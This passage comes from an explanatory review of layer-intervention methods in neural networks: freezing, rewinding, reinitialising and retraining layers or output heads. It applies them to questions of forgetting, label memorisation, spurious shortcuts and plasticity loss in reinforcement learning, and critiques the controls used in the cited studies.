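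This left open whether the body had to adapt in the inner loop during the original training for good features to emerge. So Raghu and colleagues also trained a version in which only the outer loop changed the body. It reached 46.7% accuracy with one image per class and 61.5% with five. They then removed the head and classified each image by comparing its representation with those of the labelled examples. This worked just as well, at 48.0% and 62.2%. An untrained body with random weights reached only 32.9% and 43.2%, so the learned features account for most of the performance.

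Adapting the body may still help on some tasks. Unlike ANIL, *BOIL* (2020) freezes the head in the inner loop and adapts the body. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), BOIL does better than MAML and ANIL when the new tasks come from a different domain. Raghu and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same collection of images, where reusing features should be easiest.

### Which layers forget?

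Ramasesh and colleagues trained three types of classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a separate output head for each task. Learning the second task therefore could not overwrite the first task's head, so any forgetting had to come from the body. Their experiments pointed to the highest layers as the source. As measured by CKA, those layers changed most during the second task, and rewinding them (restoring their weights to earlier values) recovered far more accuracy on the first task than rewinding the lowest layers did.

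The freezing test measured accuracy on the second task, so it shows only that the network can learn that task without changing its lowest layers. The network might have forgotten the first task just as badly with those layers frozen. A freezing test of the paper's main claim would hold the highest layers fixed and measure accuracy on the first task.

Rewinding tests forgetting more directly because its effect was measured on the first task. Rewinding the highest layers substantially raised accuracy on that task, even though the lower layers kept the weights they had after the second task. The changes in the lower layers therefore did limited damage by themselves.

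Three further experiments support this. In one, Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lower layers as they were after the second task, then rewound the remaining layers and retrained them on the first task. Retraining only the last couple of layers recovered nearly all the original accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers fitted a linear model to activity from throughout the network after it had forgotten the first task. One classifier, a ResNet, had dropped from 77% to 59% accuracy on that task, and the linear model brought accuracy back to 76%. The same procedure on an untrained ResNet gave only 42%, so most of this recovery depended on what the network had learned.

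The last experiment gave each task its own copy of the highest layers, so learning the second task did not change the first task's copy. When the copied layers made up two stages, each a block of several layers, the networks recovered much of the lost accuracy. This is close to the missing freezing test, because it protects the highest layers and measures accuracy on the first task.

### When the change moves to later layers

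In their experiments on street scenes, Kalb and Beyerer found that the early layers seemed responsible for the forgetting. To test this, they ran an image through the first n layers of the newly trained network and passed the activity to the remaining layers of the old one. If the old layers could still use that activity, the combined network should do well on clear-weather scenes. It did badly when only the first few layers came from the new network, especially if that network had been trained on fog or snow.

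The obvious remedy was to freeze the early layers and fix their normalisation averages. The table shows the results for a network trained on clear weather and then on rain. Forgetting is the number of points lost on clear-weather scenes.

| Frozen part of the network | Forgetting | Score on rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 57.8 |
| Up to the first stage | 33.5 | 57.5 |
| Up to the second stage | 29.1 | 56.2 |
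| Up to the third stage | 21.6 | 52.6 |
| Up to the fourth stage | 12.9 | 47.0 |

Kalb and Beyerer found that freezing the first stage made little difference to forgetting. When they repeated their layer-by-layer comparison on networks trained on night scenes, the drift had moved to particular later layers, where it became as severe as it had been without the freeze. The early drift was therefore not necessary for forgetting, even though it was the most visible change in the run without freezing.

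The results probably differ from those of Ramasesh and colleagues because the tasks changed in different ways. Rain, snow and fog alter the brightness, colour and texture of the whole image, and some part of the network has to adjust to that. Ramasesh and colleagues also changed the input, for example by replacing dolphins with whales as examples of aquatic mammals, and again found the largest changes in the higher layers. Those photographs differed in content but not systematically in brightness or colour.

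Kalb and Beyerer had more success when they removed the network's need to adjust. They first trained it on clear-weather scenes with randomly altered colours, then on rain without freezing any layers. Forgetting fell from 33.2 points to 19.0, and a learned mix of image alterations reduced it to 10.7.

### Compensation and reduced capacity

In the street-scene experiment, later layers made the change that the frozen layers could not. This kind of compensation can make a layer look unimportant even if it makes much of the change in an ordinary training run. Researchers can check for compensation by comparing how much the unfrozen layers' weights change with and without the freeze. They can also freeze the suspected layers together as well as separately, in case each can compensate for the other.

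A frozen layer can also start behaving differently, because training the layers below it changes its inputs. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested this on an image classifier that had learned 20 groups of objects and animals and then learned to read digits. Aguilar froze the 70% of neurons that contributed most to the network's activity and, in one version, also cut the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones. The network with the cut connections kept 57% accuracy on the old task, compared with 33% for a network trained gently with nothing frozen. When the connections stayed in place, freezing these neurons protected the old task less well than freezing a random 70%.

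Cutting connections itself disturbs the network, and it isn't always practical. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, all layers read from and write to a shared stream of activity, so changes in one layer can alter the input to frozen weights in the next.

The other common confounder is reduced capacity. A partly frozen network has fewer weights to learn with, so it may forget less simply because it has learned less. The table above shows signs of this, since freezing up to the fourth stage preserved about 20 points on clear weather but lowered performance on rain by 11. An experiment on forgetting should therefore report performance on both tasks and include a control that freezes a similar number of other weights.

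Aguilar included both when teaching 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. He measured retention as the model's lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25%.

| Frozen weights | Lowest score on the old tests |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| All attention weights | 36% |
| Attention, plus a random 35% of the feed-forward weights | 43% |
| Attention, plus a chosen 35% of the feed-forward weights | 50% |

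Attention weights move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward weights process each position separately. The model scored 58% before training. For the last row, Aguilar chose the weights whose changes he estimated would most disturb the model's activity. The chosen set scored about 15 points higher than freezing attention alone, but the random set produced about half of that gain, so only the other half can be credited to his choice of weights.

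In all four cases the model learned about 99% of the new facts, so the protected models showed no sign of having learned less. But with scores so close to 100%, the test could have missed a moderate loss of capacity.

### Finding the layers behind a training effect

Researchers have also used freezing to find where a benefit of training comes from. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, continued training a French language model on medical text. The model had learned by filling in missing words, but they had it predict the next word for a while before returning to missing words. This detour raised its average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6.

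CKA comparisons suggested examining layers 0 to 7, where the networks trained with and without the detour differed by 5 to 44 times as much as two networks trained in the usual way with different seeds. In the middle and upper layers, the difference was about the same as between seeds.

Touchent and de la Clergerie then froze layers 0 to 7 during the detour, and the score fell to 59.3, close to the score without a detour. Freezing layers 8 to 14 left it at 61.2. The two blocks are nearly the same size, so reduced capacity probably doesn't explain the drop. Freezing layers 0 to 7 only after the detour also gave 61.2, which means the important changes in these layers happened during the detour.

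They did not freeze layers 0 to 7 in a network trained without the detour, which would have been a useful control. If that also lowered performance by about two points, these layers would matter for learning medical French in general, and the original freeze would provide little evidence about the detour. They also did not test layers 15 to 21.

Copying the trained layers into another network did not reproduce the benefit. On the task where the detour had helped most, moving layers 0 to 7 into the network trained without the detour made performance slightly worse, and no block of layers recovered more than 35% of the difference between the two networks. The changes in the lower layers seem to have been necessary during training, but copying those layers afterwards was not enough. Touchent and de la Clergerie think this is because the other layers had adapted to different lower layers, much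 as in Yosinski and colleagues' control.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found a different pattern in reinforcement learning on models that reason about images. They divided each model into three equal parts. Freezing the middle or last third during reinforcement learning removed most of the improvement, while freezing the first third had a much weaker effect. In this case, copying retrained layers into a model from before reinforcement learning did improve its reasoning.

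Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a similar share of weights in nearly every layer of a language model, and inferred that reproducing its full effect requires updating every layer. But Li and colleagues' result suggests that changes in the early layers may contribute little to the improvement, at least in models that work with images. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly conflict, but the spread of changes across layers is weak evidence about which changes matter.

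A freezing result can also depend on the random seed. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer network that normally learned addition after 19,500 training steps. Freezing its output layer for the first 1,000 steps delayed this to step 33,500, while freezing its input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. With a different seed, both freezes delayed learning, so the first result alone does not show that early training of the input layer generally holds addition back.

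## Rewinding one layer of a trained network

To rewind a layer, a researcher takes a trained network, resets that layer's weights to their values from earlier in training, leaves the other layers unchanged, and tests the network without training it further. Ramasesh and colleagues did this with blocks of layers to trace forgetting to the layers nearest the output. A freezing experiment has to train the network again with a layer held fixed, but rewinding needs only saved checkpoints, so a single training run is enough to test every layer in turn.

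### Three ways to undo a layer's training

Write θ₂(t) for the weights of layer 2 after t passes through the training data. θ₂(0) are then its random starting weights and θ₂(T) its trained ones. In a four-layer network, rewinding layer 2 to the start gives

θ₁(T), θ₂(0), θ₃(T), θ₄(T)

The starting weights contain no information about the data. If the network with layer 2 rewound to those weights is as accurate as the original, then its accuracy does not depend on anything layer 2 learned, at least while the other layers keep their trained weights.

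Rewinding to a later checkpoint, θ₂(t), helps show when the layer learned something the network needs. If accuracy stays high after a rewind to pass 20 but not after a rewind to pass 5, the layer probably learned something important between those passes.

The researcher can also replace the layer's weights with new random ones. This removes both what the layer learned and its starting values. The starting values can matter even if the layer hardly changes during training, because the layers above can learn to use the specific way those values transform the input. New random weights transform it differently.

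Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, ran all three tests. (They call the first "re-initialization" and the last "re-randomization".)

### Critical and ambient layers

The simplest network Zhang and colleagues tested had three hidden layers of 256 units and an output head, and was trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Giving any one layer new random weights reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Rewinding a layer to the weights it had before training also greatly reduced accuracy when it was the first layer, but had almost no effect for the others. Zhang and colleagues call a layer critical if rewinding it hurts performance and ambient if it does not.

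The two tests showed that this network needed the particular random values its upper layers started with, because the rest of the network had adapted to them, but didn't need anything those layers had learned.

Upper layers became more robust to rewinding as the researchers widened the network. The trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify than digits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a large network trained on an easy task leaves much of its capacity unused.

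The pattern also depends on the architecture. In VGG networks, which are plain stacks of layers, the critical layers were again at the bottom. In ResNets they were spread through the network. A ResNet has a few stages, each made of blocks, and each block has a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. The first block of each stage tended to be critical. Its skip connection has to change the shape of the activity, so it can't pass the input along unchanged. Rewinding most other blocks or giving them new random weights had little effect on performance, probably because the skip connection carried most of the activity past them.

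Transformers have skip connections too. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that changing one layer of a language model often does little partly because of these connections and partly because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the change. But some layers matter much more than others. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026), ablating layer 11 of a small 30-layer model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more than 600-fold, while ablating layer 17 lowered it slightly.

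### How far the weights moved

In the MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between which layers were critical and how far training had moved each layer's weights from their starting values. This held for both the average change and the largest change in any single weight.

The evidence from larger networks is mixed, so distance is a poor but sometimes useful guide to which layers are critical. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance tracked the critical layers, but the largest single change did not. In ResNet50 the relation was weak.

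In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) rewound single convolutions in a ResNet instead of whole blocks. Rewinding most of them made little difference, but a few were critical. Neither a different measure of distance nor the spectrum of each weight matrix, which describes how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions, identified the critical ones.

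They then tried rewinding a layer only part of the way:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ(0) + α · θ(T)

At α = 1 the layer keeps its trained weights, and at α = 0 it is back at the start. Error rose steadily as α fell, but in non-critical layers α could fall a long way before the error mattered. Their score for how critical a layer is takes the smallest value of

α² · ‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖² / σ²

for which training error stays below a chosen limit, where σ is the amount of random noise added to the weights. Distance does appear in this formula. But a layer that moved a long way can still get a low score if the network works with α near zero, or if the layer tolerates a lot of noise. Summed over the network, the score ranked architectures by how well they handle new data more accurately than earlier measures did.

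Training does not follow that straight line, so *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) also rewinds layers along the path training took, and finds both versions informative.

Rewinding a layer to a later checkpoint is not always a smaller change than rewinding it to an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues found that, for many layers of a ResNet50 trained with weight decay and batch normalisation, rewinding to the end of the first pass through the training data did more damage than rewinding to the start. On CIFAR-10, a likely reason is that some layers were further from their starting weights after one pass than at the end of training. This explanation fitted the ImageNet results less well.

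### One block or many

Zhang and colleagues also compared rewinding all the residual blocks except the first in each stage ("the blocks") with never training them. The table shows error rates for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Error on new images |
|---|---|
| Intact | 8.40% |
| One block rewound to the start, averaged over the blocks | 9.77% |
| All the blocks frozen at their starting weights throughout training | 11.74% |
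| All the blocks removed before training | 9.23% |

The second and fourth rows do not show that a rewound block is worse than no block. The 9.77% is an average over experiments that each changed one block, while the last two rows are for networks with many blocks changed at once. The frozen and reduced networks also trained with the change in place, so their other layers could adapt to it.

A fairer comparison with those two networks would rewind all the blocks together. When Zhang and colleagues rewound groups of blocks, the deeper ResNets did much worse than networks that had trained with the same blocks frozen. Rewinding layers together also harmed the MNIST networks. With five hidden layers, rewinding every layer above the first at once ruined the network's performance, although networks this wide are robust to rewinding any one of those layers alone. Rewinding alternate layers did little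 harm.

So "ambient" describes a layer when the other layers keep their trained weights. This is the backup problem again, since each layer may be dispensable only because the others are intact.

### New random weights followed by retraining

Resetting a layer and then retraining the network measures something different from resetting alone. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) gave some of BERT's layers new random weights and then trained the whole model on a new language task. A fall in accuracy meant that those layers' pretrained weights had been useful for learning the task. The network kept its full size in every condition, so reduced capacity didn't complicate the results as it does in freezing experiments.

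Probes on BERT's first six layers did little better than guessing on these tasks. But keeping those layers' pretrained weights and resetting the rest greatly improved accuracy after training. The probes measured what could already be read from each layer's activations, whereas training could adapt the same weights to a new use.

With large training sets, most of the benefit came from the early layers, perhaps because the model had enough data to relearn the later ones. With only 500 examples, the results followed the probe scores more closely. Tamkin and colleagues also shuffled BERT's layers before training. On average, the shuffled model did little better than one with random weights, so the pretrained layers were useful mainly in combination.

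Pretrained weights can even hurt performance. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), giving BERT's top layers new random weights before fine-tuning improved average performance on every dataset.

### Where do networks memorise wrong labels?

Researchers have used both rewinding and retraining in a dispute about memorisation. If a researcher gives some training images random wrong labels, a network can learn those labels only by memorising them, so the researcher knows exactly which examples the network had to memorise.

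Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, looked for the layer at which each prediction settles. For a given image, they found the 30 training images that produced the most similar activity at each layer and took the most common label among them. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this label matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer.

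Predictions settled in earlier layers for typical images than for mislabelled ones. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised, the votes in the earlier layers tended to favour a mislabelled image's true class, and the random label got the most votes only in later layers. Baldock and colleagues connected this to the existing view that early layers generalise and later layers memorise.

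In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues reached the same view by measuring how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes at each layer. They trained VGG-16 on photographs from 100 classes, with half of the labels randomised. By the end of training, the last few layers had abruptly begun to group images by their random labels, while the early layers still grouped them by what they showed.

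Both comparisons show where a wrong label becomes visible, which need not be where the network stores it. An early layer might mark a memorised image with a small change in activity, which later layers gradually build up into the wrong answer.

### Retraining a layer on clean data

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested the question in several ways. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on small images, usually with 10% of the labels wrong. The mislabelled examples produced about as much total gradient (the signal that changes the weights) as the clean ones, even though there were nine times as many clean ones. No layer stood out as receiving most of its gradient from the mislabelled examples.

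The next experiment used rewinding. The networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until the 30th pass through the data. If the last layers held the memorised labels, rewinding those layers to a checkpoint before that point should have erased the labels, but it had little effect. The layers where rewinding did have an effect differed between architectures. Rewinding them also hurt performance on clean examples, so the damage could simply mean that the whole network had stopped working.

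Maini and colleagues rewound one layer to its starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the rewound layer only on correctly labelled examples. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The information needed for those labels must therefore have been in the other layers.

If the wrong labels come back, the network does not need the layer's own record of them, but if they don't, that does not prove the layer held them. Retraining may instead have found different weights that handle clean images equally well but no longer fit what the other layers stored. When one layer of the MNIST network was retrained, the score on the mislabelled images rose above 70%, then ended below 10%. The earlier score was enough to show that the layer was redundant, but a researcher who looked only at the final score would have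 missed this.

By that rule, the appendix goes slightly too far when it describes layers 4 and 5 as important for memorising mislabelled images, since the evidence is that retraining failed. Even successful retraining shows only that the layer is redundant for memorisation, and the original layer may still have contributed.

When the researchers repeated the test with unusual but correctly labelled images instead of mislabelled ones, retraining on typical images succeeded for every layer.

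### Directing memorisation to chosen neurons

Maini and colleagues then switched off the most influential individual neurons or channels one after another until the network changed its answer. This took an average of 5.1 neurons or channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean images. The important neurons for both were scattered over many layers.

This suggested a way to choose where memorisation happens. In *example-tied dropout*, some neurons in each layer are always active during training. Each training example also has a small set of reserved neurons, active only when the network sees that example. After training, the researcher switches off all the reserved neurons.

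| Dataset | Mislabelled training images, before → after | Clean training images, before → after | New images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

The first column shows how often the network gives the wrong label it was taught. Random guessing would match that label about 10% of the time, so scores this low suggest that the network now usually recognised what the image showed. Many of the clean images it no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset.

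A network trained with ordinary dropout and a sparse network of similar size both still fitted over 99% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, so a shortage of active neurons doesn't explain the result. The method proves that memorisation *can* be confined to chosen neurons, but because it changes how the network trains, it doesn't show where memorisation happens in an ordinary network.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar method to a language model trained on short stories, some of them repeated many times. A normally trained model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. In the model trained with this method, switching off the reserved neurons raised the loss on those stories to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The model performed about as well on new stories as one with standard training.

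### Test accuracy and memorised labels

Stephenson and colleagues had also rewound layers, and their result seems to point to the opposite conclusion. Memorising random labels had lowered VGG-16's accuracy on new images. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer to an earlier checkpoint, while the three layers above it kept their final weights, restored accuracy to more than 90% of the best the network had reached during training. Rewinding the last layers had a similar effect in two other architectures.

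One study measured test accuracy, which shows whether memorisation still harms the network's answers on new images. Maini and colleagues measured whether the network still gave the wrong labels to the training images it had memorised. Both results could hold in one network if the last convolutional layer causes memorisation to harm answers on new images, while other layers still carry enough information to recover the memorised labels.

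The experiments also differed in ways that could matter. Stephenson and colleagues randomised half the labels rather than a tenth, used 100 classes rather than 10, and trained for up to 1,000 passes rather than 50. The last layers may have had to change more to fit so many wrong labels. A direct test would rewind the same layer of the same network and measure accuracy on new images, on memorised labels and on the true labels of the memorised images.

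One of Stephenson and colleagues' results fits poorly with a simple account in which memorisation happens in the late layers. When they rewound single layers and measured training accuracy, the early layers' weights took longer to settle than the later layers' weights, even though the early layers' activity seemed to change little as the network memorised. Small changes in the early layers may have mattered more than the geometry suggested.

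### Language classifiers and a test with a known answer

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) trained four small language models on 12 classification tasks, with 15% of the labels wrong. They retrained layers on clean data, as Maini and colleagues had, and also swapped in layers from a model trained with the same seed on the correct labels. The swap is a good control because the two models treated clean examples almost identically. Models with swapped layers got only 0.3% of the clean examples wrong on average.

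The researchers first tested whether their methods could locate memorisation when they already knew which layers held it. Training on the mislabelled task could change only two of a model's 12 layers, while training on another task could change all of them. Retraining and swapping nearly always found the right layers. Probes and gradients ranked one of those two layers first only a little over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The test favours methods that work layer by layer, so retraining and swapping may be less accurate in ordinary training.

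In the normally trained models, changing any single layer usually removed less than 15% of the memorised labels. In two tasks that the study examined closely, removing all of them required changing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, which contradicts the simple claim that later layers memorise. But the depth varied by task, and later layers contributed more to memorisation on tasks where the model generalised better.

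Probes pointed to deeper layers than retraining and swapping did. Dankers and Titov offer an explanation by following the mislabelled examples from layer to layer. The examples moved gradually from their true class towards the wrong one, starting in the first layers, so much of this movement had happened before the wrong label was easy to see. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped the movement in every task, while replacing the top six had a similar effect in only a few.

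This resolves part of the dispute. Prediction depth and geometry can correctly show that wrong labels appear late, even though interventions show that earlier layers help to produce them. It doesn't settle how much each layer contributes in image networks, where each layer's contribution may also depend on the task and the amount of mislabelling.

### Later tests

A measurement that accumulates from layer to layer can make memorisation appear to happen in later layers than it does. In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) studied image networks trained without labels. They compared each network with another that had not seen certain images, and scored how much more consistently the first one represented altered copies of those images. In one ResNet the score rose from 0.09 at the first layer to 0.31 at the end. But each convolutional layer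 after the first added a similar amount, between 0.027 and 0.034, so the last layers scored highest mainly because their scores included the increases from earlier layers.

*Finding DoRI* (2025) compares two methods of choosing which weights to remove from an image generator so that it stops reproducing a training image. One method selected weights in only four of the seven layers examined, and the other selected weights in all seven. The paper concludes that removing a small set of weights is not enough to erase these images.

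Retraining one layer while the trained layers around it stay frozen also differs from ordinary training, where all the layers adapt to each other gradually. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) presents a better-matched test for the related problem of shortcuts, such as identifying a bird from the photograph's background.

They trained two networks in parallel from the same starting weights. The first learned from clean images. The second shared one or more blocks with the first, and its remaining blocks learned from images in which the shortcut worked. Every block trained for the same time, alongside neighbouring blocks that were still training, so only the data differed.

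No single block accounted for all the damage in any of the four architectures. Early blocks contributed most to making the shortcut available, and later blocks contributed most to losing the features that work on clean images. Added together, the effects of single blocks generally came to more than 100% of the total damage from the shortcut and less than 100% of the total damage from lost features. Testing blocks one at a time would therefore overstate the first kind of damage and miss part of the second.

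## Reinitialising the output head

Researchers can run two different tests after giving the output head new random weights. Training only the new head, with the rest of the network frozen, tests whether the final representation still supports a task that the network now fails. Continuing to train the whole network tests whether the old head was blocking further learning.

Reinitialising the output head changes more than its weights. If the body is frozen, researchers must train the new head on labelled examples, and it may learn things from them that the original network had not learned. In continued training, reinitialising the head immediately changes the network's predictions, which can have further effects.

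### Shortcuts in the head

The shortcuts that Tsoy and Konstantinov traced through the blocks of a network can also depend on how the head weights the features it receives. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

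They trained a network on all the images, froze its body, and fitted a new head to a smaller set with equal numbers of each combination. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the person's sex is the shortcut, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The body must therefore have contained enough information about the birds. But it had been trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so the information may have come from ImageNet. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new heads to other bodies. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

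| Training of the body | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, a body that had never trained on the task did almost as well as one that had. The 92.9% is therefore weak evidence that the network learned about birds despite the shortcut. The CelebA result is stronger evidence, because training on the task added 15 points over ImageNet pretraining alone, and a body trained only on the task reached 85.0%.

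Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar control on a harder test. Each image had an easy digit in its top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in its bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same kind of picture in training, the network relied on the digit and had 0% accuracy on its worst group. A new head recovered the harder feature well in two of the three versions of this task. For the control, they trained a body on the digits alone and fitted a head to the harder feature. With handwritten 7s and 9s in the bottom half, the control reached about 92% accuracy, against 99% for the body that had seen both halves. With clothes, or with cars and trucks, it did about as well as the original body. In those two versions, the new head's accuracy is no evidence that the body had learned anything about the harder feature.

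A new head cannot always remove a preference, either. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ImageNet network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new head on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture must therefore come from the body.

### New weights or new data?

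Retraining the head both reinitialises its weights and trains it on different data. Some researchers had found that retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old, which suggested that new weights or unseen images helped even without balanced data.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples independently for the original training and for the new head, from 0.05 to 1. For a fair comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on all the data, including the part set aside for the new head.

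The new head helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. On two of the four datasets, its worst-group accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance. So the balance of the data explains most of the benefit, and the right control for the effect of fresh weights is a head retrained at the original balance.

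The new head can also learn a shortcut again. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but left the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

### A new head after forgetting

The accuracy of Trivedi and Melwani's ten-task classifier on its first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000. A new output head brought it back to 0.415, so they concluded that the classifier had mostly lost access to its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

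Some of the recovery may come from the new head having fewer labels to choose from. It was trained only on the first task and could choose only among that task's ten labels, so even random guessing would score about 0.1. The earlier score of 0.000 suggests that the network had been answering with labels from later tasks.

The score also depends on how the head is fitted. Another linear readout of the final representation scored 0.468 rather than 0.415. In one place, the paper gives the original accuracy as 0.630, which would lower the recovered share from 76% to 66%.

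Trivedi and Melwani also trained a linear readout on each of the network's four blocks, at the first checkpoint and again after all ten tasks.

| Block | After the first task | After all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.468 |

In a separate run on the final network, the readout from the first block reached 0.669, or 122% of the network's original accuracy of 0.548. That percentage makes little sense as a measure of how much old knowledge survived. Trivedi and Melwani suggest that later tasks refined the early features. This may explain the small rise from 0.645 to 0.667, but the readout was already well above 0.548 before the network had forgotten anything.

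Most of the excess more likely arises because the readout is itself trained on labels. Early features tend to be general, and a linear model with labelled examples can combine them into a classifier for the first task, whether or not the network ever did so. The same caution applies to the 0.415 from the full body.

### A body that never learned the task

Trivedi and Melwani's experiments lack a control body trained only on the other nine tasks, in the same order. If a new head also reached 0.415 on that body, the original result would not show that anything specific to the first task had survived. An untrained body would be too weak a control because it lacks the features learned from those nine tasks.

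Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, ran this control on a sequence of image tasks with five classes each. They also corrected the usual measure of forgetting. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) had measured how far a new head's accuracy falls between the end of a task and a later checkpoint. Hess and colleagues divided this fall by the amount the task had added:

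relative forgetting = (A₁ − A₂) / (A₁ − A₀)

A₀ is the new head's accuracy just before the body trains on the task, A₁ just after, and A₂ at the later checkpoint. Suppose these are 60%, 75% and 62%. Training added 15 points and the body later lost 13 of them, which is 87% of its gain. Taken alone, the 13-point fall looks small and the final 62% looks like good retention.

For most tasks, the representation lost nearly everything that training on the task had added, much as the network's own predictions did. For the first few tasks, however, new heads still did much better than they had on the body before training.

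The control explains the exception. For each task, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence without that task, then compared new heads on the two bodies. The difference shrank almost to zero for every task, including the earliest, so the features that seemed to survive from early tasks could have come from later ones. A small difference may remain at the end of the sequence, but the measurements were too noisy to tell.

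Trivedi and Melwani's main test used the first task, where this effect is largest. Their images came from CIFAR-100. Hess and colleagues used different images for their main experiments, but Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) found the same rapid loss on CIFAR-100 in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* Soon after the network moved on from a task, a new head's accuracy on that task fell to about what it had been before the network trained on it.

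None of this rescues the old head, which scored 0.000 on a body that still supported the task.

### When a new head fails

A new head, like any probe, can also miss information that is there. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, applied reversible changes to the coordinates of a network's representations. When every image had the same change, a new readout scored 0.4096. When the change varied from image to image, the score fell to 0.0154. Undoing the changes brought it back to 0.4096, so the information was still there when the changes varied, but no single readout could decode it.

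The old head's accuracy is also a poor predictor of a new head's accuracy, because a head can reveal only the information that its own task requires. Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of representations whose performance on their original task differed by an average of only 0.0036. On new tasks with few labelled examples, one member of each pair outperformed the other by an average of 0.1718.

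### Resetting the head during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also train a program, called an agent, to act in an environment such as a video game. Many agents use a network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, and usually take the action with the highest predicted reward. They store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that too much training on early experience can stop an agent from learning later. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated it on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

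The agent might have failed because it collected bad data, or because its network could no longer learn from good data. To find out, Nikishin and colleagues gave the stored experience of another failing agent to a freshly initialised one. The new agent learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the trained network was the problem.

One proposal is to reset part of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Resetting only the last of five layers every 20,000 steps raised an Atari-playing agent's overall score from 0.380 to 0.478 across 26 games, with 20 seeds for each. Two agents for simulated robots also improved by about a third, but the resets covered the last three layers of one and the whole network of the other, so only the Atari result concerns the output head alone.

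Resets helped more when the agent trained more often on each piece of experience, as expected if excessive early training caused the problem. They also helped when the new weights came from the same seed as the original ones, so a lucky draw does not explain the improvement.

### Why a reset is hard to interpret

A reset may restore the network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning. But the new head also makes random predictions at first, so the agent starts to act differently. It may reach new parts of the game, and that experience may be what raises its score. Or the old predictions may have become badly wrong, and the agent benefits from losing them.

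The reset can thus affect the score by routes other than plasticity, which violates Woodward's second condition. Performance collapses briefly after each reset, which shows that the change in behaviour is large.

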